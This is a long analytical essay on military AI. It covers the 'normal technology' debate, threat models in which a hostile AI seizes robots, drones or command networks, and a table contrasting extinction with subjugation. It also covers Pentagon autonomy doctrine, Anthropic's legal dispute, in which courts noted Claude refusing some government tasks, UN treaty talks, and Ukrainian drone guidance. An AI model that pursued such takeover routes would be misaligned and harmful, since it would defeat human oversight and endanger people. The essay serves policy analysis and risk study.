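Robots that could repair power stations would still not give an AI system an army. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, argue against treating AI as a separate species that acts on its own. They compare it to electricity and the internet, which changed the world but remained technologies that people use. The commentary *Existential and/or Normal Technology* explains that believers in superintelligence tend to assume a more capable system will also be more powerful, and so they worry about how to keep control of it. Narayanan and Kapoor question that assumption.

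An engineer may understand a missile better than anyone else in the army and still be unable to launch it, because the army decides whether she gets the codes, the right post and colleagues who accept her orders. AI systems start from the same position. Twenty million copies in a data centre control no weapons, factories or bank accounts until somebody connects them. People can refuse each connection, limit the access it gives, or require the system to prove itself first on work where mistakes do little harm. An AI system with hostile aims would have to get past many such decisions, made by different organisations for different reasons.

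People would also have time to make those decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing an AI method, building it into a product and getting organisations to adopt the product. In fields where mistakes are dangerous, they say, adoption trails technical capability by decades. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan expected AI's transformative effects to take decades and wrote of catastrophic risks that "we have work to do but we’re on track". But their later *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* stresses resilience, meaning policies that help society to adapt, and says that "normal" was never meant to make that task sound trivial.

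Critics dispute the assumption that AI will be adopted slowly. *Existential and/or Normal Technology* argues that profit and the race between the United States and China will drive adoption despite the obstacles. *AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually but denies that this makes AI a continuation of earlier technologies. It also warns the West not to slow its defences while its adversaries speed up their attacks. A defence ministry that follows this advice has a reason to connect AI to weapons sooner.

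Cotra expects regulation, culture and physical bottlenecks to delay adoption within the AI industry by no more than a couple of years once the systems are capable enough. Narayanan and Kapoor's estimate of decades is for fields such as medicine, while hers is for chip designers and AI companies, so both could be right. Armed forces are hard to place between these cases because they handle dangerous equipment and have strict procedures, but their enemies may adopt the systems without waiting.

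People may also unknowingly give AI systems access to robots that were approved for other purposes. A RAND paper on robotics warns that millions of robots could be "a software update away" from becoming the bodies of hostile AI systems, but adds that existing security practices could reduce the danger if companies applied them properly. Karnofsky's essay on Cold Takes suggests that AI systems might work with unsuspecting people to manufacture robots with hidden back doors.

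Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore strongest as an account of where people can protect themselves. They give good reason to think that a clever system confined to a server is far from commanding an army, but less reason to think that governments will keep it from getting there. Ajeya Cotra describes a later world in which every country relies entirely on an automated military, and says that AI systems could then easily take over if they wanted to. By that time, institutions would already have granted the access that Narayanan and Kapoor want them to guard.

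### Extinction and defeat

The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that studies and campaigns on these dangers, replied to RAND that conquerors seldom win by killing everyone. In May 1940 the Netherlands surrendered after the bombing of Rotterdam, which killed about 1,150 of the country's 9 million people, or roughly 0.01%. An AI system could likewise try to break people's ability and will to resist. Once in control, it could take centuries to kill people if it wanted them dead, build the robots it lacked in the meantime, and even order some people to kill others.

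RAND and Karnofsky were never answering the same question, because Karnofsky also counts enslaving or containing everyone as defeat. If 800,000 people survived under guard, RAND would record a failed attempt at extinction and Karnofsky a complete defeat. The two outcomes make different demands on the attacker:

| | To kill everyone | To defeat everyone |
|---|---|---|
| **Objective** | Extinction | Any aim that people stand in the way of |
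| **Physical control** | Enough to reach the last isolated survivors | Enough to overcome or deter armies and prevent a shutdown |
| **Secrecy** | Until people can no longer stop the killing | Until people can no longer stop the takeover |
| **Independence from people** | Complete | Partial, if enough people work for it |

Defeat is easier in every row, most clearly in the last. Cotra argues that AI systems would have to be self-sufficient before they killed the last person, but might take over the world and keep firm control of it while still depending on people for important physical work. This dependence therefore gives a hostile system a strong reason not to kill everyone soon, but protects people much less against a system that wants to rule.

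But the Dutch example makes conquest look easier than it would be. The 0.01% leaves out the soldiers who died in the preceding days of fighting, and the Germans already had an army in the country. The Dutch could also expect most people to survive an occupation. People who believed an AI system meant to kill them all would have nothing to gain by surrendering, so the system would have to convince them otherwise. And after the Dutch surrendered, other countries went on fighting Germany. An AI system trying to defeat everyone would have to subdue or deter all the nuclear-armed states.

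RAND has studied loss of control separately from extinction. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a situation in which human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. Another RAND project used a scenario in which AI controls robots, drones, and water and power supplies. People could lose control in either sense without humanity coming close to extinction, so the finding that people are hard to exterminate is of little help in deciding how governments should prepare for loss of control.

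With extinction set aside, the dispute is about how many people an attacker would need and whether it could make them obey. If it needed tens of millions of workers, it would have to govern something like a large country, where engineers could sabotage the grid and miners could stay at home. It would need police or soldiers to make them work, and human ones could also refuse. If it needed only a few thousand workers and had armed machines to guard them, refusal would be much less effective. Lee expects that an attacker would need the larger number for decades. Cotra expects the number to fall much sooner, and armed forces that replace their crews with software would reduce it further.

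## The case for faster weapons under human command

Armed forces replace crews with software to prepare to fight other armed forces, not hostile AI. They maintain that commanders can stay in charge of weapons that do more on their own.

### Why armed forces want them

An enemy who cannot shoot down a remotely piloted drone can jam its radio link instead. If the drone can finish the attack alone, jamming achieves much less.

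Speed matters most in defence. A missile that appears 30 kilometres from a ship and flies at 1,000 metres per second arrives in 30 seconds. In that time the crew must notice it, decide that it is hostile and shoot it down, perhaps with ten more behind it. Navies therefore let some guns fire by themselves. Speed also matters in attack. An army that needs twenty minutes to find and strike a rocket launcher will usually miss one that moves every ten minutes, while an army that needs two minutes has a good chance of hitting it.

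Trained people are scarce too. If every drone needs its own pilot, an army can fly only as many drones as it has pilots, but one person might supervise twenty drones that mostly fly themselves. Machines can also go where a commander would hesitate to send soldiers. Hegseth also argues from cost. The United States has long bought small numbers of very expensive weapons, and in the speech reported by The Straits Times he said the country now needs "both quality and quantity".

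Finally, an army that waits for a person to approve each strike may lose to an enemy that does not, and its rules will then protect nobody. Andrew Hoskins, who studies AI and war at the University of Edinburgh, considers the human in the loop an illusion, but he accepts this argument from necessity. A country facing an existential threat "will use whatever means possible", he said in *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*, an article from UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian state-backed outlet. Ukraine is fighting for its survival, yet its defence ministry still requires people to verify targets in the final stage of an interception, at least on paper.

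These arguments are strongest for missile defence, where the targets are objects, the danger is obvious and there is no time to deliberate. They are weaker for weapons that search for vehicles or people on the ground, because a mistake there is more likely to kill civilians and a delay is less likely to be disastrous. The argument about rivals can also reinforce itself, since each side's preparations give the other a reason to hurry.

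### Whether precise machines would spare civilians

Supporters of military AI also make a humanitarian case. A frightened soldier may shoot first because waiting could get him killed, while a machine can wait because its owners can accept losing it. Software might also catch mistakes before anyone fires.

Bloomberg reported in June 2026, in an article carried by NDTV, that several targeting experts hoped software could check a proposed target against public sources such as Google Maps and flag anything odd for a person to review. Earlier that year, a strike had hit an elementary school beside a Revolutionary Guard naval base in the Iranian city of Minab, killing an estimated 120 children. The Pentagon announced an investigation. If the planners did not know that the building was a school, such a check might have warned them, though Bloomberg did not report what caused the strike.

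AI software could plausibly reduce civilian deaths, but so far nobody has shown that it does. To test this, somebody would have to compare the number of civilians killed in similar strikes with and without the software, and also count the strikes. If AI halved the number of civilians killed per strike but led to three times as many strikes, the total would rise by half.

Another difficulty with the humanitarian argument for full autonomy is that a person can read the software's warning and still make the final decision. The map check is a good reason for giving targeting staff better tools, but not for removing them from the decision.

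### American policy from directive to doctrine

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It allows autonomous weapons that pass its reviews, so a person need not approve every strike. An officer who switches on a ship's gun in open sea, expecting only missiles to come within range, may have exercised enough judgment in advance. The same officer would need to think much harder before releasing a weapon over a town. The word "appropriate" allows for both cases, which makes the standard practical but hard to enforce.

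In April 2026 the US military approved a new version of its targeting doctrine, the official procedures for deciding what to fire at. It did not publish the document, but Bloomberg saw it. A new chapter describes current practice as "human in the loop", with a person initiating actions, and then discusses future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". That would put the human on the loop, able to veto actions but not required to approve them. The chapter adds that the speed of future war and the progress of adversaries "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

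The doctrine also urges caution. Commanders remain responsible for following the law of war whatever tools they use, and they must avoid relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight. An appendix on past attempts to automate targeting warns that automation does not replace human thinking. The military acknowledges that decisions made with AI pose serious moral and legal dilemmas, for which it needs "unambiguous ethical guidelines" that the document does not supply.

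When Bloomberg asked about the changes, a Pentagon official replied that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. This does not strictly contradict the doctrine, because the official was describing the present and the new chapter is about the future. But the official did not define a "critical" decision, and American warships already carry guns that can pick out and shoot down missiles by themselves. The statement holds only if those guns do not count as AI, or if firing them is not a critical decision. And "always" cannot be a promise about future weapons while the military expects something else in its own planning document.

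In early June President Trump directed the armed forces and national security agencies to adopt AI faster, as Weaver (2026) reported in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*. His memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days, until early September, to update Directive 3000.09. In July Tan (2026) argued for updating the existing definitions instead of replacing them, in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline or, if it did, what it changed. This matters because the directive's requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment" is the main written restraint on how far commanders can follow the doctrine towards full autonomy.

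### The Autonomous Warfare Command

A team called Project Agincourt is still designing the command that Hegseth announced on 30 September, and has until 1 October 2027 to make it ready for its first operations. Hegseth took the name from the battle of 1415, in which English archers with cheap longbows beat a larger French army in expensive armour. Vincent (2026) pointed out in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the French went on to win the war.

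Hegseth wants the command to do more than buy drones. According to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command*, he said the lesson of Ukraine was that armed forces need a system for adapting quickly, with soldiers, engineers and companies working together near the front, and not that one type of drone wins wars. The mission the Pentagon has approved includes "winning the cost exchange", which means destroying expensive enemy equipment with cheap weapons.

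A memo of 30 November requires the team to consult Congress about the command's powers by the end of December, and the Pentagon to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January 2027. Accounts differ on how much of this needs new law. Vincent writes that Congress must authorise a new command. According to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, the president can create one himself and notify Congress within 60 days, although the Senate would have to confirm the commander, and the special budget and purchasing powers might require legislation. A Senate committee has proposed a similar command in its defence bill. The army's acting secretary has already ordered it to speed up autonomous artillery, combat vehicles and systems for breaching obstacles, aiming to field them by the 2028 financial year.

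Owen West and Max Strasiser, who run the project, wrote in a letter of 19 October that they would expand or cut systems based on competitions, exercises and performance in combat, as MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* reported. This is a sensible way to find out whether a weapon works, but it would not automatically show whether a person can stop it. None of the milestones that Vincent lists concerns supervision, which leaves that question to the reviews under Directive 3000.09.

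### The dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 a contract dispute became a public fight over who may set limits on military AI. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's AI model, Claude, since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed many military uses, including offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes what followed, mostly from facts that neither side disputes.

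In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove every restriction on Claude and allow it "for all lawful uses". In January, Hegseth ordered the department to put a similar clause in every contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare.

Congress and the courts already limit what the armed forces may do, and Pentagon officials objected to a supplier adding limits of its own. Under Secretary Emil Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told him the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to request an exception to one of Anthropic's red lines. An officer under attack would hardly have time for that call. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, which supported the government in court, accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business,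 but said in a statement from the institute that it could not embed itself in military systems while "reserving a private veto over lawful operations".

Anthropic objected on grounds of reliability. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare dependably, and that the company had based its proposed limits on what it knew about how its models fail. He agreed that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he offered several times to help it move to another supplier. On surveillance, he argued that AI made possible kinds of monitoring that the law had never anticipated, so "lawful" was not a sufficient limit.

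Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and called the company's concerns understandable, but gave it three days to accept. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it. Within hours OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon.

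The formal exclusion followed on 3 March and rested on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures in March and ruled for the company on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair chance to respond first. She also found that Anthropic did not fit the law's definition of a supply chain risk, which concerns sabotage or subversion by an "adversary". Michael had weakened the government's case by writing to Amodei about the contract, the day after the formal exclusion, that "we are very close here". Lin did not order the Pentagon to buy Claude, and she said it was free to choose another supplier.

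The case in Washington went the other way. In April the appeals court declined to suspend the second exclusion during an active military conflict, and on 25 September it upheld that exclusion by two votes to one in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The law covers manipulation of a product by "any person", and the majority held that this requires no bad intent, as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains. The majority also found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress had meant to guard against threats such as foreign sabotage, not against an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product.

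Much of the disagreement is about what Anthropic could do to a model in military use. In the California case, no one rebutted the evidence that the company could not see the Pentagon's prompts, or alter or switch off a deployed model. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that the Washington majority thought it reasonable to fear that a defence system might "fail to engage", because Anthropic could train restrictions into Claude before delivery. The judges pointed to tasks that Claude had refused to do for government users. The California order describes one such refusal, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

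The majority's fear is reasonable, since soldiers could die if a model refused to act during an attack. But the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and any such model might behave unexpectedly in combat, whatever its maker intends. The fear is therefore a reason to avoid a supplier who insists on limits, but it is at least as good a reason not to let any such model fire weapons.

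Anthropic asked the full Washington court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree. Lin's order still blocks the broader measures, while the Washington ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' military work. Neither decision depends on whether an AI model is reliable enough to choose whom to kill.

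The dispute does bear on one of the four ways to step in, refusing to serve, though Anthropic was refusing as a company rather than as a soldier. An army can replace one pilot who refuses an order far more easily than software built into many of its systems, which helps explain the Pentagon's alarm.

### Keeping command real

The conditions that make autonomous weapons useful also make them hard to command. Jamming that stops a pilot from steering a drone also blocks an order to recall it, and an incoming missile leaves a person little time to veto the weapon's response. An army short of people may assign one operator to twenty drones. If all twenty pick a target within the same minute, the operator has three seconds to review each.

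Commanders can still exercise control in advance. They can restrict a weapon to one kind of target, a small area and a short time, or decide not to launch it. This works well while events stay close to what they expected, but less well if a bus drives into the area after the communication link is lost, because the commander chose to launch before the bus was there.

Defenders of this position have to show that when a person watches the weapon, watching changes what happens. Hoskins doubts that it does, because operators are under such strong pressure to defer to a fast and authoritative machine. The value of the safeguard depends largely on how much time the operator has and how well the screen shows what the weapon is about to do, so calling it an illusion goes too far. Armed forces can measure its effect by running exercises with jamming, several attacks at once and some deliberately wrong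 targets, and counting how many of the attacks on wrong targets the operators stop. West and Strasiser wrote that their new systems "will not be declared ready on paper", and the command that people are supposed to have over those systems should also be tested in practice.

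## The case for binding limits on autonomous weapons

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots and more than half the members of the CCW want binding rules on autonomous weapons. Their main reason is that the law of war requires attackers to make judgements that depend on knowing what will be struck, when and where. An operator also needs to know what the weapon is about to hit to be able to stop a wrong attack. The ICRC's *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* stresses that users of these weapons often lack that knowledge.

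### What the law asks of an attacker

States agree that the existing law of war covers autonomous weapons. Three of its rules cause most of the difficulty.

The rule of distinction requires attackers to aim at fighters and military objects, never at civilians. A weapon set to attack lorries of a certain size and engine heat may hit an army supply lorry or a farmer's lorry full of grain. A user who has no idea which it will hit has not really aimed at either.

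Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military gain. An army may destroy a tank in an empty field, but perhaps not the same tank beside a crowded market. Even if software can recognise the tank in both places, someone still has to judge whether destroying it would justify the harm to civilians. A user who launched the weapon an hour earlier could not have known that civilians would be nearby.

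The rule of precaution requires attackers to take feasible steps to spare civilians. A commander who wants to destroy a radar next to a school can wait until the children have gone home, but a weapon that chooses when to strike may attack while they are in class.

The three rules cause little trouble for a ship's gun that fires only at missiles over open sea. The legal argument is much stronger against weapons that roam widely for a long time.

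The case for binding limits is also stronger for weapons that target people. A tank remains a military object throughout the day, but a soldier who is wounded or tries to surrender gains legal protection, and a sensor may not detect the change. In its August 2026 working paper, the ICRC found it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which using autonomous weapons against people would not carry a significant risk of breaking the law.

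### Blame, dignity and spread

Stop Killer Robots told the CCW's expert group in its *Statement on Box V* (2026) that people can bear meaningful responsibility for a weapon only if they have meaningful control over it. If an autonomous weapon destroyed a clinic, the commander might have chosen a reasonable area and target profile, and the programmer might have written the recognition software three years earlier for a different war. Criminal law mostly punishes people for what they intended or knowingly risked, so a prosecutor might find nobody to charge. The state would still be responsible, because states answer for what their armed forces do with any weapon. But the gap in individual responsibility matters because the fear of prosecution helps make commanders careful.

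The argument from dignity is that killing someone because a sensor reading matched a profile is wrong even if the match was correct, since no human considered whether that person should die. ICTJ's *UN and Red Cross Step Up Call for International Rules* (2026) reported that in August the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, and the president of the Red Cross, Mirjana Spoljaric, warned that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line", by which they meant machines targeting humans autonomously.

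Artillery crews also kill people they never see, though somebody at least chose the place and the moment. The crew inside a tank is a harder case for the dignity argument. The Red Cross would let an autonomous weapon attack the tank, and the crew would also die without anybody having considered them. The dignity argument alone cannot explain why the tank is different, but the legal argument can, because a tank is easier to identify than a person and does not become a civilian.

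Autonomous weapons could also spread to people who ignore the law. The UN human rights office warned that armed groups and criminal organisations could increasingly get hold of weapons that target people unless states prohibit them, Anews reported. The Red Cross adds that police forces might use such weapons, although human rights law allows them to use force only as a last resort. A treaty would not bind armed groups as it binds states. It could reduce the number of weapons these groups buy, capture or receive from armies, but it would do less to stop them from putting freely available software on shop-bought drones.

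### Ban some, restrict the rest

The proposed treaty would prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot predict, and those that target people. It would restrict all others by type of target, area, duration, situation and scale of use, so that human operators keep control. "It's not about banning all autonomous weapon systems," the Red Cross official Cordula Droege said in The News International's *AI weapons could soon be impossible to control, Red Cross warns*. Stop Killer Robots wants much the same rules, but describes the first prohibited group as weapons that people cannot meaningfully control.

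The ICRC wants to limit autonomous weapons to targets that are "military objectives by nature", such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships, which rarely become civilian objects. A civilian bus, in the ICRC's example, can change status quickly. An army may attack the bus while it is carrying troops, but once they get off and it returns to its normal route, it is a civilian object again, even though it looks the same on the weapon's sensors.

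Under these rules a navy could keep its missile-defence guns. An army could release a drone to hunt tanks, but not lorries, for an hour in a small area that it had checked for civilians. It could never release one to hunt infantry, even in a strip of no man's land that every civilian had left. A commander defending that strip might fairly complain that the ban protects no civilians there, but the Red Cross would answer that it protects wounded and surrendering soldiers.

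A protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons banned blinding lasers before they came into wide use, and the Red Cross cites this as proof that states can act early. But armies could fight well enough without blinding lasers, whereas many now believe they need autonomous weapons to win. The precedent shows that the convention can stop a weapon in advance, but not that it can stop one the major powers want this much.

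### What the experts agreed about human control

The expert group adopted its final text on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. The text requires "control and human judgment" to make sure armies comply with the law.

The wording leaves room for disagreement about when a person has to exercise that control. In an earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS had called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", including a human assessment of the legal obligations. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the chair asked delegations whether that control was always necessary while the weapon selects and attacks its target, or whether a person could exercise it beforehand.

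The final text seems to accept both direct and indirect human control. Italy's delegate described the control as direct or indirect the following week, according to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Another United Nations transcript shows that Türkiye had put a narrower reading on record before the adoption. It said that the text sets no legal standard beyond existing law, does not require constant direct control, and permits autonomous functions within limits that a human authorised in advance. If Türkiye is right, a weapon could strike with no human involved at that point and still count as under human control, because a commander had approved the mission.

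In the final week of talks, negotiators removed much of what the treaty's supporters wanted. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on weakening the draft. Negotiators cut references to design and development, ethics, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability (being able to reconstruct afterwards what the weapon did and why). Brazil regretted that the text no longer recognised the existing ban on weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate or limit. That ban is the legal basis for prohibiting unpredictable weapons, so omitting it weakens the first half of the two-part proposal.

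Brazil and Human Rights Watch nevertheless considered the text good enough to start negotiations. Agreement on any text was unusual. The United States also praised the result, particularly the definition and the paragraphs on human judgement.

### The vote and the Review Conference

In October, the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved a resolution calling on states to negotiate an instrument. According to a Red Cross statement quoted by Anews, 163 states supported it. Such resolutions do not oblige anyone to negotiate, and an "instrument" need not be a treaty.

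Fewer states supported a treaty specifically, but their number was growing. Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted over 70 states in favour of negotiations in August, Human Rights Watch counted 76 in early September, and Stop Killer Robots counted more than 95 for a treaty in November. Ukraine, which has more reason than most countries to want autonomous weapons, was among the states that supported or would accept a protocol, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), which draws on The Guardian.

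The CCW's Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed that it launch negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control or accountability, according to an Associated Press report carried by WFTV. The convention has 128 members and decides by consensus, so any member could block the proposal.

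Russia, the United States and Israel led the resistance to negotiating an agreement on autonomous weapons, mainly because they did not want the result to be binding, as ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026) reported. Russia's procedural objections also forced the UN conference to cancel several formal meetings, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026).

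The members reached a compromise after 4 a.m. on Saturday 21 November. Some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", the conference president said in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The experts will therefore "elaborate" an instrument in 2027 and 2028 (some reports translate this as "develop"), and recommend in 2028 whether it should become a binding protocol. ABC Color still called the work formal negotiations. The choice of "elaborate" over "negotiate" may matter little if states want a treaty in 2028, but if they do not, it allows them to finish the work without one.

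Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, was right to say that the path to a binding instrument was "still open", but the same states will be able to block it in 2028. Austria had warned in September that another mandate only to deliberate would not solve the remaining problems. The new mandate goes further by requiring the experts to produce an instrument, but it gives opponents no new reason to accept a binding one.

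Supporters could pursue a treaty outside the CCW. Stop Killer Robots has suggested the General Assembly, where a single country cannot veto the start of negotiations. States made the treaties against landmines and cluster munitions outside the CCW, and neither Russia nor the United States joined them. Singapore told the September meeting that a treaty on autonomous weapons would hardly be effective without the states that have significant capabilities in them. South Africa wants negotiations but prefers to keep them in the CCW, because separate forums could deepen the divisions.

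### Whether a treaty would add anything

Russia mainly replies that the law of war already applies in full. It told the September meeting that it saw no convincing argument for extra restrictions. It said that human control was important for obeying the law and that each state should decide what form that control takes. It also claimed that autonomous weapons have large advantages under that law. India warned against stigmatising new technology and asked for more time to deliberate.

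Supporters answer that existing law sets a standard without saying what meets it, like a law against dangerous driving with no speed limit. Austria said that without common rules, each country would develop its own interpretation. The ICRC adds that clear rules would spare manufacturers costly redesigns. In response to the claim that new weapons are more humane, it says that recent high-technology wars have brought civilians widespread devastation. That is a reason to be wary of the claim, but it does not isolate the effect of autonomy, because commanders in those wars also ordered many strikes.

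The objection about verification is harder to answer. An inspector can count missiles and measure a warhead, but two drones can look identical when only one waits for a person's approval, because the difference is a software setting. Even if an inspector examined the software and confirmed the setting, the army could change it the next day. States are also unlikely to allow the examination. Türkiye said expressly that nothing in the experts' text should require anyone to share source code or training data.

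Supporters can reply that states already accept many rules of war even though nobody can verify compliance in advance. No inspector can confirm that a pilot weighed the civilian harm, but the rule that she must do so still shapes her training and orders. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) points out that many states must also review new weapons themselves under Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions. France and the United States both said that the experts still had to work out how to review modified weapons, which for software could mean a review after every update.

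Investigators could find some violations after an attack. Wreckage and witnesses might show that drones had hunted people across a whole district, and a weapon's records might show who set its limits. Such investigations would work best for the ban on targeting people, because the victims are visible, and worst for a rule requiring human supervision. They also depend on traceability, which the experts deleted from their text. A treaty without traceability could still guide states that mean to comply, but it would give them little assurance about an enemy they suspect of cheating.

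### An AI system that disobeys

After the conference, the Red Cross gave a newer reason for urgency. In a statement quoted by ABC Color, it said AI systems were showing that they could act beyond the control of the people who develop, test or use them.

A treaty binds states, which then make rules for their soldiers, officials and companies. It cannot bind an AI system. A government may obey because it fears sanctions or wants others to obey too, and a general may obey because he fears prison, but a misaligned AI system might not care about any of these things.

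A treaty can change how states build and supply the weapons that a hostile AI system might one day control. If armies had no drones designed to hunt people, the system would have to modify other weapons first. Limiting how long a weapon can operate would also help if engineers built the limit into the hardware, because the system could rewrite a limit set only in software. Engineers could use a small battery, for example, or a self-destruct timer that the main software cannot access.

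Remotely piloted drones would remain a weak point. The proposed rules do not restrict them because a person picks each target. If an AI system took over the pilot's controls, it could attack people with a drone that complied with the treaty. According to the United Nations transcript, the chair's view is that the definition depends on what a weapon can do, whatever its designers intended. That would cover a drone with an unused autonomous mode, but not an ordinary one that an AI system flies through the operator's controls. To prevent such a takeover, states would have to control what can connect to their command networks, which is more a matter of computer security than of targeting law.

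## How much of the fighting machines already do

Most military drones still have a human pilot, so the number of drones in a war is a poor measure of how much machines do on their own. An unmanned weapon has nobody on board, but it is autonomous only if it also selects and attacks targets without further human action. Tech Policy Press' *Military AI* notes that people often use "autonomous" for machines that merely follow a preset programme.

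In April 2026 President Volodymyr Zelenskyy announced that Ukrainian forces had captured a Russian position using only drones and ground robots. He said the Russians surrendered and Ukraine had no casualties. Ukraine's ground robots completed more than 22,000 missions in the first three months of the year, or about 240 a day, according to The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots*.

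None of this makes the robots autonomous. According to *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, people steered dozens of robots and drones by remote control in a similar attack near the village of Lyptsi in December 2024. Kateryna Bondar wrote the study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research organisation in Washington, after dozens of interviews with soldiers, officials and manufacturers. It appeared in March 2025, and many of its figures are from 2024. *In the Ukraine war, new ground-based drones are playing a key role* (Kakissis, 2026) reports from eastern Ukraine on the units that run the ground robots.

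### Finding and identifying targets

Machines already do much of the searching. Ukraine's Zvook network listens for aircraft with microphones spread over about 20,000 square kilometres. Its software distinguishes drones and missiles from cars, birds and people, identifies the type, and usually puts it on a shared digital map within 12 seconds. CSIS puts the false alarm rate at 1.6%. Ukraine now leaves many radars off until Zvook detects something, because a working radar gives away its position. But when Russia introduces a new type of drone, engineers need about a week to collect enough recordings for the software to recognise it.

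Another system, Griselda, transcribes intercepted Russian calls and searches thousands of chat messages for reports of enemy equipment. Its founder says it cuts human labour by 99%, a figure The Decoder describes as unverified.

Video still takes more human work. Software ranks live drone feeds by how much activity they seem to show, so that analysts don't spend hours watching empty fields. When CSIS studied the system, people still did most of the work of classifying and recording what the feeds showed. Drones can also carry their own recognition software, which had an average range of one kilometre in combat, up from 300 metres in earlier versions. Both armies try to fool it with camouflage and inflatable tanks, so engineers have to keep retraining it.

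### How terminal guidance works

Terminal guidance takes over the tracking and the strike after a person has found the target and decided to hit it. It helps pilots with the end of the flight, which is the hardest part. Their video can arrive two or three seconds late, enough time for a lorry doing 60 kilometres an hour to move 33 to 50 metres. Hills and buildings can block the signal. Portable jammers protect the most valuable vehicles out to 200 or 300 metres, so the pilot may lose control just before impact.

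A pilot using a module from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law flies the drone close enough to see a target, such as a lorry, and switches the module on. One algorithm then follows the lorry from frame to frame while another flies the drone, and a neural network keeps correcting the lorry's outline as it moves. If the pilot switches the module on before the drone comes within range of a jammer, the drone no longer needs its link to the pilot. The module costs between $50 and $100.

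Such systems reliably reach a vehicle but not a particular part of it, so they may disable a tank without destroying it. On VGI-9, one of the most widely used, a pilot who still has a link can adjust the aim slightly, for instance towards thinner armour. A person approves every one of these strikes, though software flies the last stretch.

CSIS reports that this kind of guidance raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. An army needs an average of 1.3 drones per hit at a 75% success rate, down from nearly seven at 15%. The study also estimates that one or two drones can often do what used to take eight or nine, which is roughly consistent with those figures.

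These hit rates come from interviews, not a controlled comparison, although people from several military organisations and companies agreed on them. They also depend on the pilot. The same study reports that highly skilled pilots hit 30–50% of the time without guidance, and Kirichenko (2025) reports a rise from that range to about 80%. Guidance therefore roughly doubles a good pilot's hit rate but might multiply an average pilot's by five. Its largest effect may be to make beginners useful, since a soldier can learn to operate it in half an hour to a day.

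### What has changed since 2024

AI guidance was rare when Bondar did her interviews. Ukraine ordered 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million drones it built that year. According to Breaking Defense (2025), she estimated that the armed forces wanted at least half of the drones they bought in 2025 to have AI guidance. But the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, found in 2025 that neither side was yet using AI drones at scale, according to Business Insider's *Ukraine says the drones that hit Russian aircraft used AI*.

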